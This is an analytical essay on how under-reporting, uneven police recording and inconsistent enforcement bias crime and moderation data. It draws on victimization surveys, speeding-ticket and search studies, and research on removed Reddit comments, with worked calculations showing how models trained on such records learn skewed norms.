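Victim surveys have the same limit. They help to estimate the catch rate for acts that someone has already classified as offences, but they don't show whether a borderline act was a violation.

### From a report to an arrest

Even when a victim reports a crime, the police may not record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites an example from Kensington that shows why reporting and recording should be considered separately. Middle-class residents' complaints were likely to reach the police and be accepted. White working-class residents also complained, but the police tended to reject their reports. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. The last two groups would both be underrepresented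 in the record, but encouraging people to report would do little for those whose reports the police reject.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales directly measured how often police record the crimes reported to them in *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014). Inspectors checked original reports from the public to see whether each force had recorded a crime when the national rules required it. They estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The failure rate was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences.

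The inspectorate then returned to the forces, and by the early 2020s it estimated that they were recording over 90% of crimes. A rise in the recording rate for violence from 67% to 90% would increase recorded violence by about a third, even if the actual amount of violence stayed the same. A model trained on the later data might then learn that the public or the police had become stricter about violence.

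The last step is solving the crime. American police call a crime "cleared" when they have arrested and charged someone and passed the case to a court. They also count some cases in which they have identified the offender but can't make an arrest, such as when the offender has died. A cleared crime may therefore go unpunished, because the offender may never be arrested or the arrest may not lead to a conviction. The Home Office's rates for England and Wales are stricter, because they count only charges and summonses.

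Losses at different stages can partly cancel out. In the 2024 survey, owners were about three times as likely to report a stolen vehicle as another theft. But in the FBI's national figures for 2019, the police cleared 13.8% of motor vehicle thefts and 18.4% of other thefts. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates gives about 10% for vehicles and 5% for other thefts, so a stolen vehicle is only about twice as likely to lead to a clearance. An audit that considered only reporting would therefore overestimate the distortion. The years differ, and the calculation assumes that the police recorded every report, but the direction of the correction is clear enough.

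The chance of arrest can also depend on the offender's race or other characteristics, so even a separate arrest rate for each kind of crime may hide differences in treatment.

### Robbery and rape in the 2024 record

Tapp and Coen's figures make it possible to follow two offences from the survey into the record. In 2024 the survey estimated 642,150 robberies and 560,890 rapes or sexual assaults, which is 1.1 robberies for each rape or sexual assault. The police learned of 73.4% of the robberies and 23.6% of the rapes and sexual assaults:

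- Robbery: 642,150 × 0.734 ≈ 471,000
- Rape or sexual assault: 560,890 × 0.236 ≈ 132,000

Robbery and rape or sexual assault were about equally common among victims, but 3.6 robberies reached the police for each rape or sexual assault. This gap is due entirely to differences in reporting.

Applying the arrest rates from Fogliato and colleagues' older data, 35% for robbery and 29% for rape, would widen the gap a little, to a ratio of about 4.3. This figure is rough because it combines data from different years and places, and because the survey's category includes sexual assaults other than rape.

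However, most of the distortion disappears if we use the reporting rates for 2023, when the police learned of 42.4% of robberies and 46.0% of rapes and sexual assaults. Applying these rates to the 2024 counts gives about 272,000 reported robberies and 258,000 reported rapes or sexual assaults, a ratio of just under 1.1. The calculation therefore suggests that the police record either tripled the frequency of robbery relative to rape and sexual assault or left it almost unchanged, depending on which year's rates we use.

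Victims' habits are unlikely to have changed this much in a year. Sampling error, the variation that arises because a survey interviews only some households, may explain part of the difference. It is usually measured by the standard error. If nothing else is wrong with the survey, an interval of about two standard errors on either side of an estimate will include the true value in about 95% of samples.

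The 2024 estimates had larger standard errors than usual because the Bureau was introducing a new questionnaire and gave the old one to only about half the sample. Tapp and Coen's figures come from that half, which included 109,341 people in 69,396 households, compared with about 240,000 people in 150,000 households in a typical year. Halving a sample increases the standard error by about 40%. Serious crimes are also rare. At the estimated rates, we would expect a sample this size to experience only about 240 robberies and 220 rapes or sexual assaults in a year, and calculating reporting rates divides these small groups further.

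Tapp and Coen nevertheless mark both changes as statistically significant at the 95% level. If the true reporting rates had stayed the same, sampling alone would produce a change as large as either of these less than 5% of the time. But they tested 18 overlapping categories of crime, so we would expect about one to pass by chance. Four passed, which suggests that something did change, although robbery also contributes to the category of violent crime with a weapon. The size of the change is more doubtful, because statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be exaggerated.

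Combining the two years gives reporting rates of about 57% for robbery and 34% for rape and sexual assault. Robbery would then be overrepresented relative to those offences by a factor of 1.7, which seems a better working estimate than 3.1 or 0.9. Anyone using it to correct a model should still try a range of values.

Combining many years also has a drawback, because reporting habits may drift. *Criminal Victimization, 2016*, by Morgan and Kena, reports that the police learned of 42% of violent crimes and 36% of property crimes that year. By 2024 the figures were 48% and 30%. If both changes are real, violent crime went from slightly better represented than property crime to much better represented, and Quetelet's ratios were not constant even over eight years.

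### When the questionnaire changes

The survey is the standard for judging the police record, but its results depend on how interviewers ask the questions. Because the Bureau assigned the old and new questionnaires at random in 2024, both halves of the sample should have experienced about the same amount of crime. Any difference between their answers comes from the questionnaire or from chance.

In *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, Truman and Tapp (2026) report 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people from the old questionnaire and 28.7 from the new one. The property crime rate was 97.6 per 1,000 households with the old questionnaire and 138.0 with the new one, but only the new figure includes vandalism. Without vandalism, the new rate is 127.6, so the increase is 31% rather than 41%.

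Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observed that the two questionnaires generally differed more for crimes that victims often leave unreported. The estimates for 2024 mostly fit this pattern:

| Offence | Police informed (old questionnaire) | Old estimate | New estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% |
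| Other theft | 25% | 10,618,790 | 13,930,220 | +31% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% | 1,609,650 | 1,868,170 | +16% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% |
| Robbery | 73% | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | 841,120 | 1,190,520 | +42% |

Motor vehicle theft is a clear exception. For the other offences, a plausible explanation is that incidents people don't report to the police are also easier to forget or leave out of an interview, so better questions recover more of them. If so, the old survey underestimated the dark figure most for the offences where it was largest.

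The new estimates also affect the example of robbery and rape. Estimated robberies slightly outnumbered rapes and sexual assaults under the old questionnaire, but under the new one there were about 1.5 rapes or sexual assaults for each robbery. The new estimates differ by about 284,000, with a standard error of about 181,000 if their errors are independent, so it is uncertain which offence was more common.

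A reporting rate from one questionnaire should not be applied to a count from another. Based on results from the old questionnaire, police learned of about 132,000 rapes and sexual assaults. If none of the additional incidents counted with the new questionnaire had reached the police, the reporting rate would fall from 24% to 15%. If victims had reported those incidents at the same rate as the others, it would stay at 24%. Truman and Tapp's preliminary figures for 2025 contain no reporting rates, and the Bureau plans to publish its final report in 2027.

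Something similar happened at the previous redesign, in 1992, when the survey added more cues to help people remember incidents. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that the new procedures raised the measured rate of rape by 157%, assault by 57%, theft by 27% and burglary by 20%. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign would have mistaken these increases for a rise in crime.

The Bureau now warns against comparing estimates from the new questionnaire with those from the old one. Comparisons within the new series are safer, but they also need care. The Justice Department called the 2025 fall in violent crime the largest since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026). The 25% figure in the headline excludes simple assault. Total violent crime fell by about 10%, from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000 people, which was not a statistically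 significant change. The survey also lost two months of interviews when federal funding lapsed in 2025, and the other four months of that half-year were given extra weight to compensate.

Comparisons with police data also require care over definitions. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) leaves simple assault out of the survey's violent crime rate because the police measure does not include it. The police figure still includes homicide, which the survey can't measure. Even when the definitions are aligned as closely as possible, the difference between the two figures is not simply a count of unreported crime.

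### Bogotá's reporting rates

Differences in reporting between places can mislead a model even when its training data include no arrests. Many police departments have used software to predict "hot spots", places where crime is likely to concentrate, so they can send patrols there. Critics have mostly worried about training these systems on crimes that officers discover, since officers find more crime where they patrol more. Victims' reports seem an obvious improvement because a victim can call the police from anywhere.

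In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, to test how uneven reporting affects predicted crime hot spots. They generated crimes from survey data on victimization and reporting in the city's districts, then passed only some of them to the prediction system, at rates that differed by district. Because they had generated the crimes themselves, they could compare the predicted hot spots with where crime was actually concentrated, which is impossible with police records alone.

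The predictions shifted away from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting, towards districts where crime was high or moderate and people reported more of it. Police who followed these predictions could send too many patrols to some areas and too few to others.

Suppose one district has 1,000 burglaries and residents report 20% of them, while another has 600 and residents report 50%. The system receives 200 reports from the first district and 300 from the second, so it ranks the second as more dangerous. Ten years of such data would give the system a very accurate estimate of where people report burglaries, but the ranking would still be wrong.

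Using victims' reports removes the effect of where police choose to patrol, but not the effect of whether victims choose to call. In the catch rate, this removes some differences in the later stages but none in r(x). Similarly, if a forum trained a moderation model on users' complaints instead of moderators' removals, the complaints would still overrepresent the topics whose readers complain most.

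The simulation takes its reporting rates from a survey and treats them as the true rates, so its results depend on the survey's accuracy. It also concerns where crime happens rather than which acts are wrong, but the calculation is the same if we replace the two districts with two kinds of act.

A simulation can't reveal this problem if it gives every place the same reporting rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime data and applied one fixed reporting probability to all neighbourhoods, though it acknowledged that varying it would affect the results. With a single rate, chance may distort the ranking of neighbourhoods, but reporting will not systematically favour one over another. The study also treated the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that had happened, so the data it took as true already reflected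 any earlier differences in reporting.

Many places have no survey detailed enough to estimate reporting rates by district. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more limited check that uses only crime records. It finds areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and tests whether one area's reporting profile differs from the others'. According to the paper, such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. An unusual profile could reflect unusual crime, and if residents of all the similar areas distrust the police equally, none of them will stand out.

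## Checking whether enforcers treat the same conduct alike

Victims largely decide which offences the police hear about, but enforcers can also distort the record by treating the same conduct differently depending on who did it. People often suspect this when sanction rates differ between groups. In an early draft of *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2018) estimate that Black people made up about 14% of Florida's drivers from 2006 to 2010 but received 18% of the state highway patrol's speeding tickets.

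These figures don't show bias on their own, because a group's sanction rate depends on what its members do as well as on how enforcers respond:

S_g = Σ p_g(x) s_g(x)

Here p_g(x) is the share of group g's acts that are of kind x, and s_g(x) is the rate at which enforcers sanction those acts. Enforcers treat two groups alike if s_g(x) is the same for both groups at every x.

Suppose police cite 1% of drivers who speed a little and 5% of drivers who speed a lot, whichever group they belong to. If 20% of the speeders in group A and 40% of those in group B speed a lot, police will cite 1.8% of A's speeders and 2.6% of B's. B's rate is 44% higher without any bias. Police can also be biased when the rates are equal. If only 10% of the speeders in group B sped a lot, equal treatment would give B a rate of 1.4%. Police who cited B's drivers 29% more often at every speed would raise that to 1.8%,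 the same as A's.

Researchers have tried to solve this by finding a benchmark, meaning the population that officers could have stopped. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, list several candidates, including residents, licensed drivers, and drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. None of these shows who was speeding. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) note that researchers almost never observe the motorists at risk of a stop. Researchers can work around this by comparing stops made in daylight with stops made after dark, when officers have trouble seeing a driver's race. A record of how fast everyone was driving, made by someone other than the police, would be stronger evidence.

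### Speeding at the same speed

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses such a record from the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose driver phone app sends a location "ping" every ten seconds. The study covers 222,838 drivers in Florida between 2017 and 2020, and its main analysis uses 19,356,683 pings. The researchers calculated each driver's speed from the distance between consecutive pings and looked up the features of the road.

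They then obtained Florida's records of speeding citations and matched them to Lyft drivers by licence number and time. For each citation, they had to find the ping that recorded the speeding, since the driver would have slowed down by the time of the stop. They preferred pings on roads with the speed limit the officer had written down, then faster pings, then pings closer to the time of the stop. To infer race from drivers' photographs, names and home locations, they trained a model on the drivers who were registered voters, about 46% of the total, because Florida's voter records include self-reported race. In *Police Give More Speeding Tickets to Minority Rideshare Drivers Than White Ones*, Franzen (2023) reports that "minority" meant Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander.

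Police were 24 to 33% more likely to cite a minority driver than a white driver travelling at the same speed, and minority drivers paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The figures vary with the statistical method.

We can make this comparison without knowing what speed the authorities really want. The tolerance they intend above the posted limit is the same for everyone, so v(x) is the same for both groups. If officers never cite an innocent driver, s(x) = v(x)c(x), and v(x) cancels when we divide one group's citation rate by the other's. The 24 to 33% is therefore an estimate of how much higher the catch rate is for minority drivers.

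Data on stopped drivers alone could not have shown this. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers give the example of officers who stop minority drivers at any speed but white drivers only for the worst offenses. The two groups of stopped drivers would then have driven differently, so we would learn little from comparing their fines.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether officers might cite minority drivers more often because those drivers have more accidents or are more likely to reoffend. They found no significant difference in either rate and concluded that the likely cause was animus against minorities. This conclusion is weaker than the finding about citations because it depends on ruling out other explanations. Officers who wrongly believed that minority drivers crash more often would produce the same pattern without any hostility.

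The design has other limits. The Ford School of Public Policy (2025), where one of the researchers works, notes in *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* that the analysis includes only about 1,400 citations. That is roughly one for every 160 drivers, too few to say much about particular officers or places. Lyft drivers have good reason to avoid tickets, and they speed less than other people, so the result may not hold for other drivers. It may not hold in other states either. To issue a citation, an officer must stop a driver and decide against a warning, and the gap could arise at either point. A speed calculated over ten seconds can miss a short burst that an officer saw, though this would distort the comparison only if such bursts were more common in one group.

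### When the officer chooses the recorded speed

Many enforcement records describe the conduct, but the description can't always replace an independent measure, because the enforcer may have misreported what happened. In Florida, the fine for speeding rises by about $75 when a driver is charged with going 10 mph over the limit rather than 9. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, found that about a third of the highway patrol's speeding tickets were for exactly 9 mph over, and fewer than 1% were for 8 or 10. Drivers don't control their speed that precisely. Officers were writing down a lower speed than they had observed, as a favour.

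Officers did not give these discounts equally. In EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), Goncalves and Mello report that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Minority drivers might have been going faster, and discounted tickets don't show the original speed. But about a third of officers almost never gave discounts, so their tickets could be used to estimate how fast the drivers stopped by other officers were going. This works only if lenient and strict officers stop similar drivers. Goncalves and Mello found that, after accounting for time and place, a driver's characteristics did little to predict which type of officer wrote the ticket.

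On the strict officers' tickets, minority drivers were going only slightly faster than white drivers. In the 2018 draft, Goncalves and Mello estimated that lenient officers were about six percentage points more likely to give a discount to a white driver than to a minority driver. Within a given location, 83% of the gap would have disappeared if officers had treated minority drivers as they treated white drivers, and differences in speed explained the other 17%.

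A model that adjusted for the speed on the ticket would miss unequal treatment in how officers record speeds. Suppose two drivers both go 20 mph over the limit, and the officer writes "9" for one and "20" for the other. Each driver pays the standard fine for the recorded speed, so the officer seems fair. A forum could have the same problem if moderators filed one user's insult as "off-topic" and another's as "harassment". Comparing the penalties for each category would not reveal that the moderators had categorized the same conduct differently.

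### What a model would learn

Suppose police cite 0.1% of white drivers for each mile per hour over the limit, so 1% of those going 10 over, and cite minority drivers 30% more often at every speed. A model learns these rates and treats a speed as unacceptable once the chance of a citation reaches 1.3%. On a road with a limit of 50 mph it would find:

| Speed | White drivers cited | Minority drivers cited |
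|---|---|---|
| 55 mph | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| 60 mph | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 63 mph | 1.3% | 1.69% |

The model would put the effective limit at 63 mph for white drivers and 60 for minority drivers. A driving assistant that used these estimates to warn people about tickets would give accurate advice, but if it used them to decide how fast the road authority wants people to drive, it would hold minority drivers to a stricter rule that no authority made.

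If the model could not distinguish the groups, and they were equally common, it would set a single limit of about 61 mph. But removing race from the data often isn't enough, because other information can stand in for it. In ten American cities, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found a strong correlation (0.83) between the racial make-up of an area's residents and that of the drivers police stopped for speeding there (*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*). A model that knows where each stop happened can therefore recover much of the removed information about race.

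### When the disparity runs the other way

After reading about speeding tickets, someone might expect police to arrest Black offenders at a higher rate for every kind of crime. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite for assault and robbery. Each offence they studied involved one victim and one offender, and police had recorded each person as Black or White. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

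| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the offences happened. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within Memphis, where 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and within the Nashville area, where 54% did. But 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in the Nashville area. If each area had 1,000 assaults and its police arrested both groups at the area's overall rate, police across the two areas would arrest 37% of Black offenders and 48% of White offenders. This 11-point gap would come entirely from location. The actual gap across the two areas was 15 points.

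Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. The city accounted for 36% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by White offenders, and its police made arrests at less than half the rate of police in the rest of the state.

Even within individual police agencies, arrest rates were generally somewhat higher for White offenders, so location did not explain the whole difference. Fogliato and colleagues also tried to adjust for the details of each incident, such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. Their estimates of the effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included, so they drew no causal conclusion about race.

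Fogliato and colleagues discuss two hypotheses for why police would make fewer arrests where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, which would mean fewer arrests of Black offenders because most of these crimes involve a victim and an offender of the same race. Or people in communities that police have treated badly may be less willing to help an investigation. Both could be true, and the data contain too little about witnesses' cooperation to tell them apart. Police agencies may also record crimes differently, and some jurisdictions require officers to make an arrest in domestic violence cases.

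If the first hypothesis is right, the low arrest rate is a failure to protect Black victims, and calling it lenience towards Black people would be odd. A model trained on these arrests could learn that assault is more acceptable when the victim is Black.

Suppose a researcher took the Lyft result as a general rule and divided Black offenders' arrest rates by 1.3 to correct for excessive enforcement. The robbery arrest rate for Black offenders would fall from 19% to 15% while the comparison rate stayed at 36%, so the correction would widen the gap. The two findings can both be true because traffic officers choose whom to stop among many speeding drivers, while a robbery investigation usually starts with a victim's report and depends on finding the offender.

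The direction of a racial disparity can vary between cities, even for a single offence. Cai and colleagues used driving data from about 270,000 people to measure how much speeding took place in each police beat, or patrol area, in ten cities. The share of driving time that people spent speeding had almost no relationship with a beat's racial make-up, but enforcement often did have one. Their estimates imply that, after adjusting for speeding, a beat in Mesa, Arizona, where 75% of residents were not white would have about 2.9 times as many speeding stops as one where 25% were not. In Houston it would have about 45% fewer. The average across the ten cities was about 20% more.

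One reason for the variation is that police make most of their speeding stops in a few places. In each city, areas with 10% of the population had 56% to 76% of the speeding stops, so which roads a department chooses to patrol can determine which group gets more tickets. The driving data did not include drivers' race, so the study measures unequal treatment of places and can't show whether officers treated two drivers on the same road differently.

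### Judging searches by what they find

Phones can record speed, but nobody has a similar record of which cars contain drugs. Police find out only by searching, and they search few of the cars they stop. To check whether officers search people fairly, researchers often use a hit-rate test, which compares how often searches of each group find something. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea behind the test for bank loans.

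Simoiu and colleagues show how comparing the success rates of searches can mislead. Suppose officers can easily distinguish two types of driver within each race. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The lower rate for Black drivers suggests bias against them, even though officers applied the same standard to everyone.

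Bias affects the threshold, which is the weakest suspicion that leads to a search, while the hit rate is an average over everyone searched. Suspicion of most of those people may have been far above the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The hit-rate test can also hide bias. Suppose half the Black drivers have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 90% chance, and officers search all of them. White drivers have either a 10% or a 50% chance, and officers search only those at 50%. The hit rate is 50% for both groups, so the test detects no bias, even though officers search Black drivers who have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and don't search white drivers with the same chance.

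In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) suggest comparing search rates as well as how often searches find contraband. If officers search one group more often and those searches find contraband less often, both comparisons point to a lower threshold for searching that group. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each probability of carrying contraband always rises or always falls as that probability increases. This condition held approximately in data on policing, bail, lending and law schools, although the probabilities in those data were estimates.

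The combined test, applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The hit-rate test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research.

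The combined test can still fail when it is easier to tell guilty people from innocent people in one group than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. But the same figures could arise if officers were biased against blue drivers, searching them when the chance of finding contraband seemed to be at least 25%, but requiring at least 30% for red drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think this could easily happen in practice. For example, innocent people who expect police to mistreat them may look as nervous as guilty ones.

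A hit-rate test also needs a fact that doesn't depend on the enforcer's opinion, such as whether a searched car contains drugs. For a removed comment, the nearest thing to a hit is a removal that survives an appeal. If moderators reversed far more of their removals for one group of users, that would be some reason to suspect a lower standard of evidence for that group. But another moderator decides the appeal and may have the same bias, and users who expect to lose may not appeal.

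### Bias against a group and inconsistency between enforcers

Enforcers can treat the same conduct differently without favouring any group, because they disagree about how strict to be. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in the published version of *A Few Bad Apples?*, estimate that 42% of Florida Highway Patrol officers discriminated in giving discounts. But officers also differed greatly in how often they gave discounts to anyone, and Goncalves and Mello later found that the officer's identity predicted a discount much better than the location or the driver's characteristics did.

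Inconsistency between officers can create a gap between groups even if every officer is impartial. Suppose lenient officers give a discount to 60% of drivers and strict officers give none. If 60% of white drivers and 40% of minority drivers meet a lenient officer, 36% of white drivers and 24% of minority drivers get a discount. Something similar happened in Florida, where the strictest officers disproportionately worked in counties with many minority drivers. Goncalves and Mello calculated that removing the 5% of officers with the most severe bias would hardly narrow the overall gap in discounts, while moving lenient officers to those counties would almost eliminate it.

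If strict and lenient enforcers handle a similar mix of cases, their inconsistency makes the norm a model learns less precise but doesn't bias it against anyone. Suppose half of a force's officers ticket everyone they see going more than 10 mph over the limit, and the other half wait until 20. Drivers going 15 over will get a ticket half the time. A model will learn an uncertain norm at that speed, even though each officer is completely predictable. Recording the officer's name will resolve this in a way that collecting more tickets won't. Moderators on a forum can disagree in the same way.

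Knowing who issued each ticket still doesn't show which officers are applying the intended norm. In Florida, the written schedule of fines supports the officers who never give discounts. But under the highway patrol's handbook, members are to take whatever enforcement action they "deem necessary" for safety, which also gives the lenient officers some support.

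## Training a model on moderation decisions

In 2025, Kim and colleagues published subreddit classifiers trained on removed comments that were more than eight years old. Researchers reuse old removals because a comment's text disappears from public view once a moderator removes it, so they can only use comments that someone saved beforehand. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used the same collection to work out which norms Reddit's communities share. Several teams have since trained models on it, and its gaps carry over to their work.

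### From removed comments to eight norms

When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces the text with a tag and stops showing who wrote it and where. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, a paper about the data, describes a program that saved comments as users posted them from May 2016 to March 2017. After 24 hours, the program checked which comments now carried the tag and recovered their text from the saved copies. The data excludes comments that users deleted themselves, which Reddit marks differently.

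The program found 4,605,947 removals. The team discarded 101,502 that were warnings from AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules set by moderators, and 1,051,623 that were replies to removed comments. Moderators had explained that removing a comment sometimes removes all its replies too, whatever their content, so almost a quarter of the removals could have been side effects of removing someone else's comment. The team also left out non-English subreddits and those with fewer than 5,000 removals. This left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits, none of which came with a reason for the removal.

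The team derived norms from these comments in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number of randomly chosen comments that were still up.
2. All 100 classifiers judged every removed comment, as if someone had posted it in each subreddit in turn.
3. The team kept the comments that at least 85 classifiers would have removed. A topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, found ten topics in them.
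4. Three people read ten comments from each topic and wrote down which norm they thought the comments had broken.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified eight "macro norms", which hold across most of Reddit. They distinguish these from meso norms, which some groups of subreddits share, and micro norms, which are specific to one subreddit. The macro norms prohibit misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, pornographic links, verbal attacks on Reddit or its subreddits, abuse and criticism of moderators, name-calling or telling people they are too sensitive, and opposing views about Donald Trump. Which views count as opposing depends on the subreddit.

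The norm about Trump shows a weakness in the method. The 85 votes come from classifiers, which can flag the same word even when moderators removed it for different reasons, so the method can count different norms as one. In Kim and colleagues' later analysis of the same removals, the word "Trump" had a removal score of 1.00 in r/Games, 0.93 in r/history and only 0.58 in r/politics. Moderators of a gaming forum probably remove talk of Trump because it is off topic, while moderators of a partisan forum remove it because they disagree with it.

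The norms also depend on the people in the fourth step. A topic model can group comments that share insults, but someone has to read them and decide that the insult is the problem. The readers used their own sense of what is wrong with a comment, which the removals alone would not have supplied.

### How much the moderators missed

The surviving comments in the first step serve as examples of acceptable behaviour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) tested how many such comments were really violations. It looked for breaches of the eight macro norms among comments still online in 97 of the 100 subreddits, because Reddit no longer hosted the other three. It also widened two of the definitions. For example, the norm about Trump became one against inflammatory political claims in general.

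Most comments break no norm, so reading them at random would have been slow. Park and colleagues instead trained 97 new classifiers on removed and surviving comments and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the classifiers marked for removal. They ran the classifiers on 485,000 comments from 2016–17 and 188,000 from the last three weeks of December 2020. Crowd workers who had passed a training test then reviewed a sample of the flagged comments. Three workers read each comment, and the majority decided whether it was a violation.

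One calculation for r/videos shows how the pieces fit together. The classifiers flagged 25% of the sampled comments. About 20% of flagged comments were violations, and so were about 1% of unflagged ones:

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 5.75%

Park and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times with newly drawn random samples to see how much the result could vary by chance. For r/videos, the median was 5.95%, and 95% of the results fell between 2.16% and 9.22%.

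The paper reports a recall of 0.99 for the classifiers, meaning that they flag 99% of all violations. In the r/videos example, recall is closer to 0.87, because 1% of the unflagged comments are violations and there are many unflagged comments. The estimate already allows for these misses, but the 1% figure would be based on only four or ten violations, since the paper says in one place that its first author checked 400 unflagged comments and in another that the number was 1,000. If the true rate were 2%, the estimate for r/videos would rise by 0.75 percentage points.

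Across all 97 subreddits, violations made up 6.25% of the comments still online in 2016–17 (95% interval 5.36% to 7.13%) and 4.28% in 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). The results section makes clear that these figures exclude comments moderators had removed, though the abstract describes them as shares of "all comments". The introduction gives slightly higher figures for all comments, 6.39% and 4.44%, but then also uses 4.44% for comments that remain online.

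To find out what share of violations moderators had caught, Park and colleagues also had workers read 776 removed comments from 2016–17 and 188 from 2020. They estimated that moderators had removed 4.86% of violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

At a violation rate of 4.44%, about 444 of every 10,000 comments from December 2020 break a norm. Moderators remove 47 of these and leave 397. A model trained on removals will treat those 397 as examples of acceptable behaviour. They are only about 4% of the surviving comments but 89% of all the violations, so most violations are labelled acceptable in the training data.

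The figures for 2020 are slightly inconsistent. If 4.28% of surviving comments are violations and moderators catch 10.54% of violations, then about 4.5% to 4.7% of all comments should be violations, assuming moderators remove between 1% and 5% of comments. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and the 89% figure doesn't depend on it.

The estimates for 2016–17 also imply, though the paper does not report it, that most removals were not for the violations it counted. Those subreddits had about 252.6 million surviving comments, so 6.25% of them is 15.8 million missed violations. If these were 95.14% of all violations, moderators had removed about 0.8 million, which is only around 30% of the removals in the collection. The other 70% must have been made under local rules, prompted by something other than the comment's text, or made by mistake.

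### Why rarely enforced norms suffer most

Moderators missed some kinds of violation more often than others. The second column below gives the share of each kind that they removed in 2016–17. The last two columns show what a classifier would learn from balanced data in two hypothetical subreddits, one where moderators remove 1% of comments and one where they remove 5%.

| Violation | Removed | Score if 1% of all comments are removed | Score if 5% are removed |
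|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic link | 34.53% | 98% | 91% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.17% | 97% | 87% |
| Calling someone too sensitive | 12.87% | 94% | 74% |
| Inflammatory political claim | 4.30% | 82% | 46% |
| Misogyny or vulgarity | 4.13% | 81% | 45% |

Balancing the data to include equal numbers of removed and surviving comments raises the odds that a comment in it was removed. For misogynistic or vulgar comments, the true odds of removal are 4.13 to 95.87. A subreddit that removes 1% of comments has 99 surviving comments for every removed one, so balancing multiplies the odds by 99, giving a score of 81%. In a subreddit that removes 5%, balancing multiplies them by only 19, giving 45%. Both removal rates are realistic. The removals in the collection are about 1% of the comments in these subreddits, and Kim and colleagues put the usual rate on Reddit at about 5%.

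With the usual cut-off of 50%, the first classifier labels misogyny a violation and the second labels it acceptable. Yet in this example, moderators remove the same share of misogynistic comments in both subreddits, and the second subreddit's moderators remove more of everything else. If they enforced a rule about post formats more strictly, a classifier trained on their decisions could become more likely to label misogyny acceptable.

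Real moderators who remove more comments overall would probably catch more misogyny too, and real classifiers do not recognise each kind of violation perfectly. The first two removal rates are also rough, because each of those kinds made up less than 1% of the violations still online. Even so, a kind of violation that moderators remove less often than the average comment will look permitted after balancing.

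### Were the missed comments really violations?

Park and colleagues used removals to find the comments that removals had missed. This seems circular, because their classifiers would tend to flag comments resembling those that moderators already remove. The check of unflagged comments partly addresses this problem, since it would have revealed where the classifiers missed breaches of the eight norms, but not breaches of any other norm. The eight norms were drawn from removals, so they could not include a norm that moderators never enforced, and Park and colleagues deliberately left out local rules. Their estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high if we count every norm.

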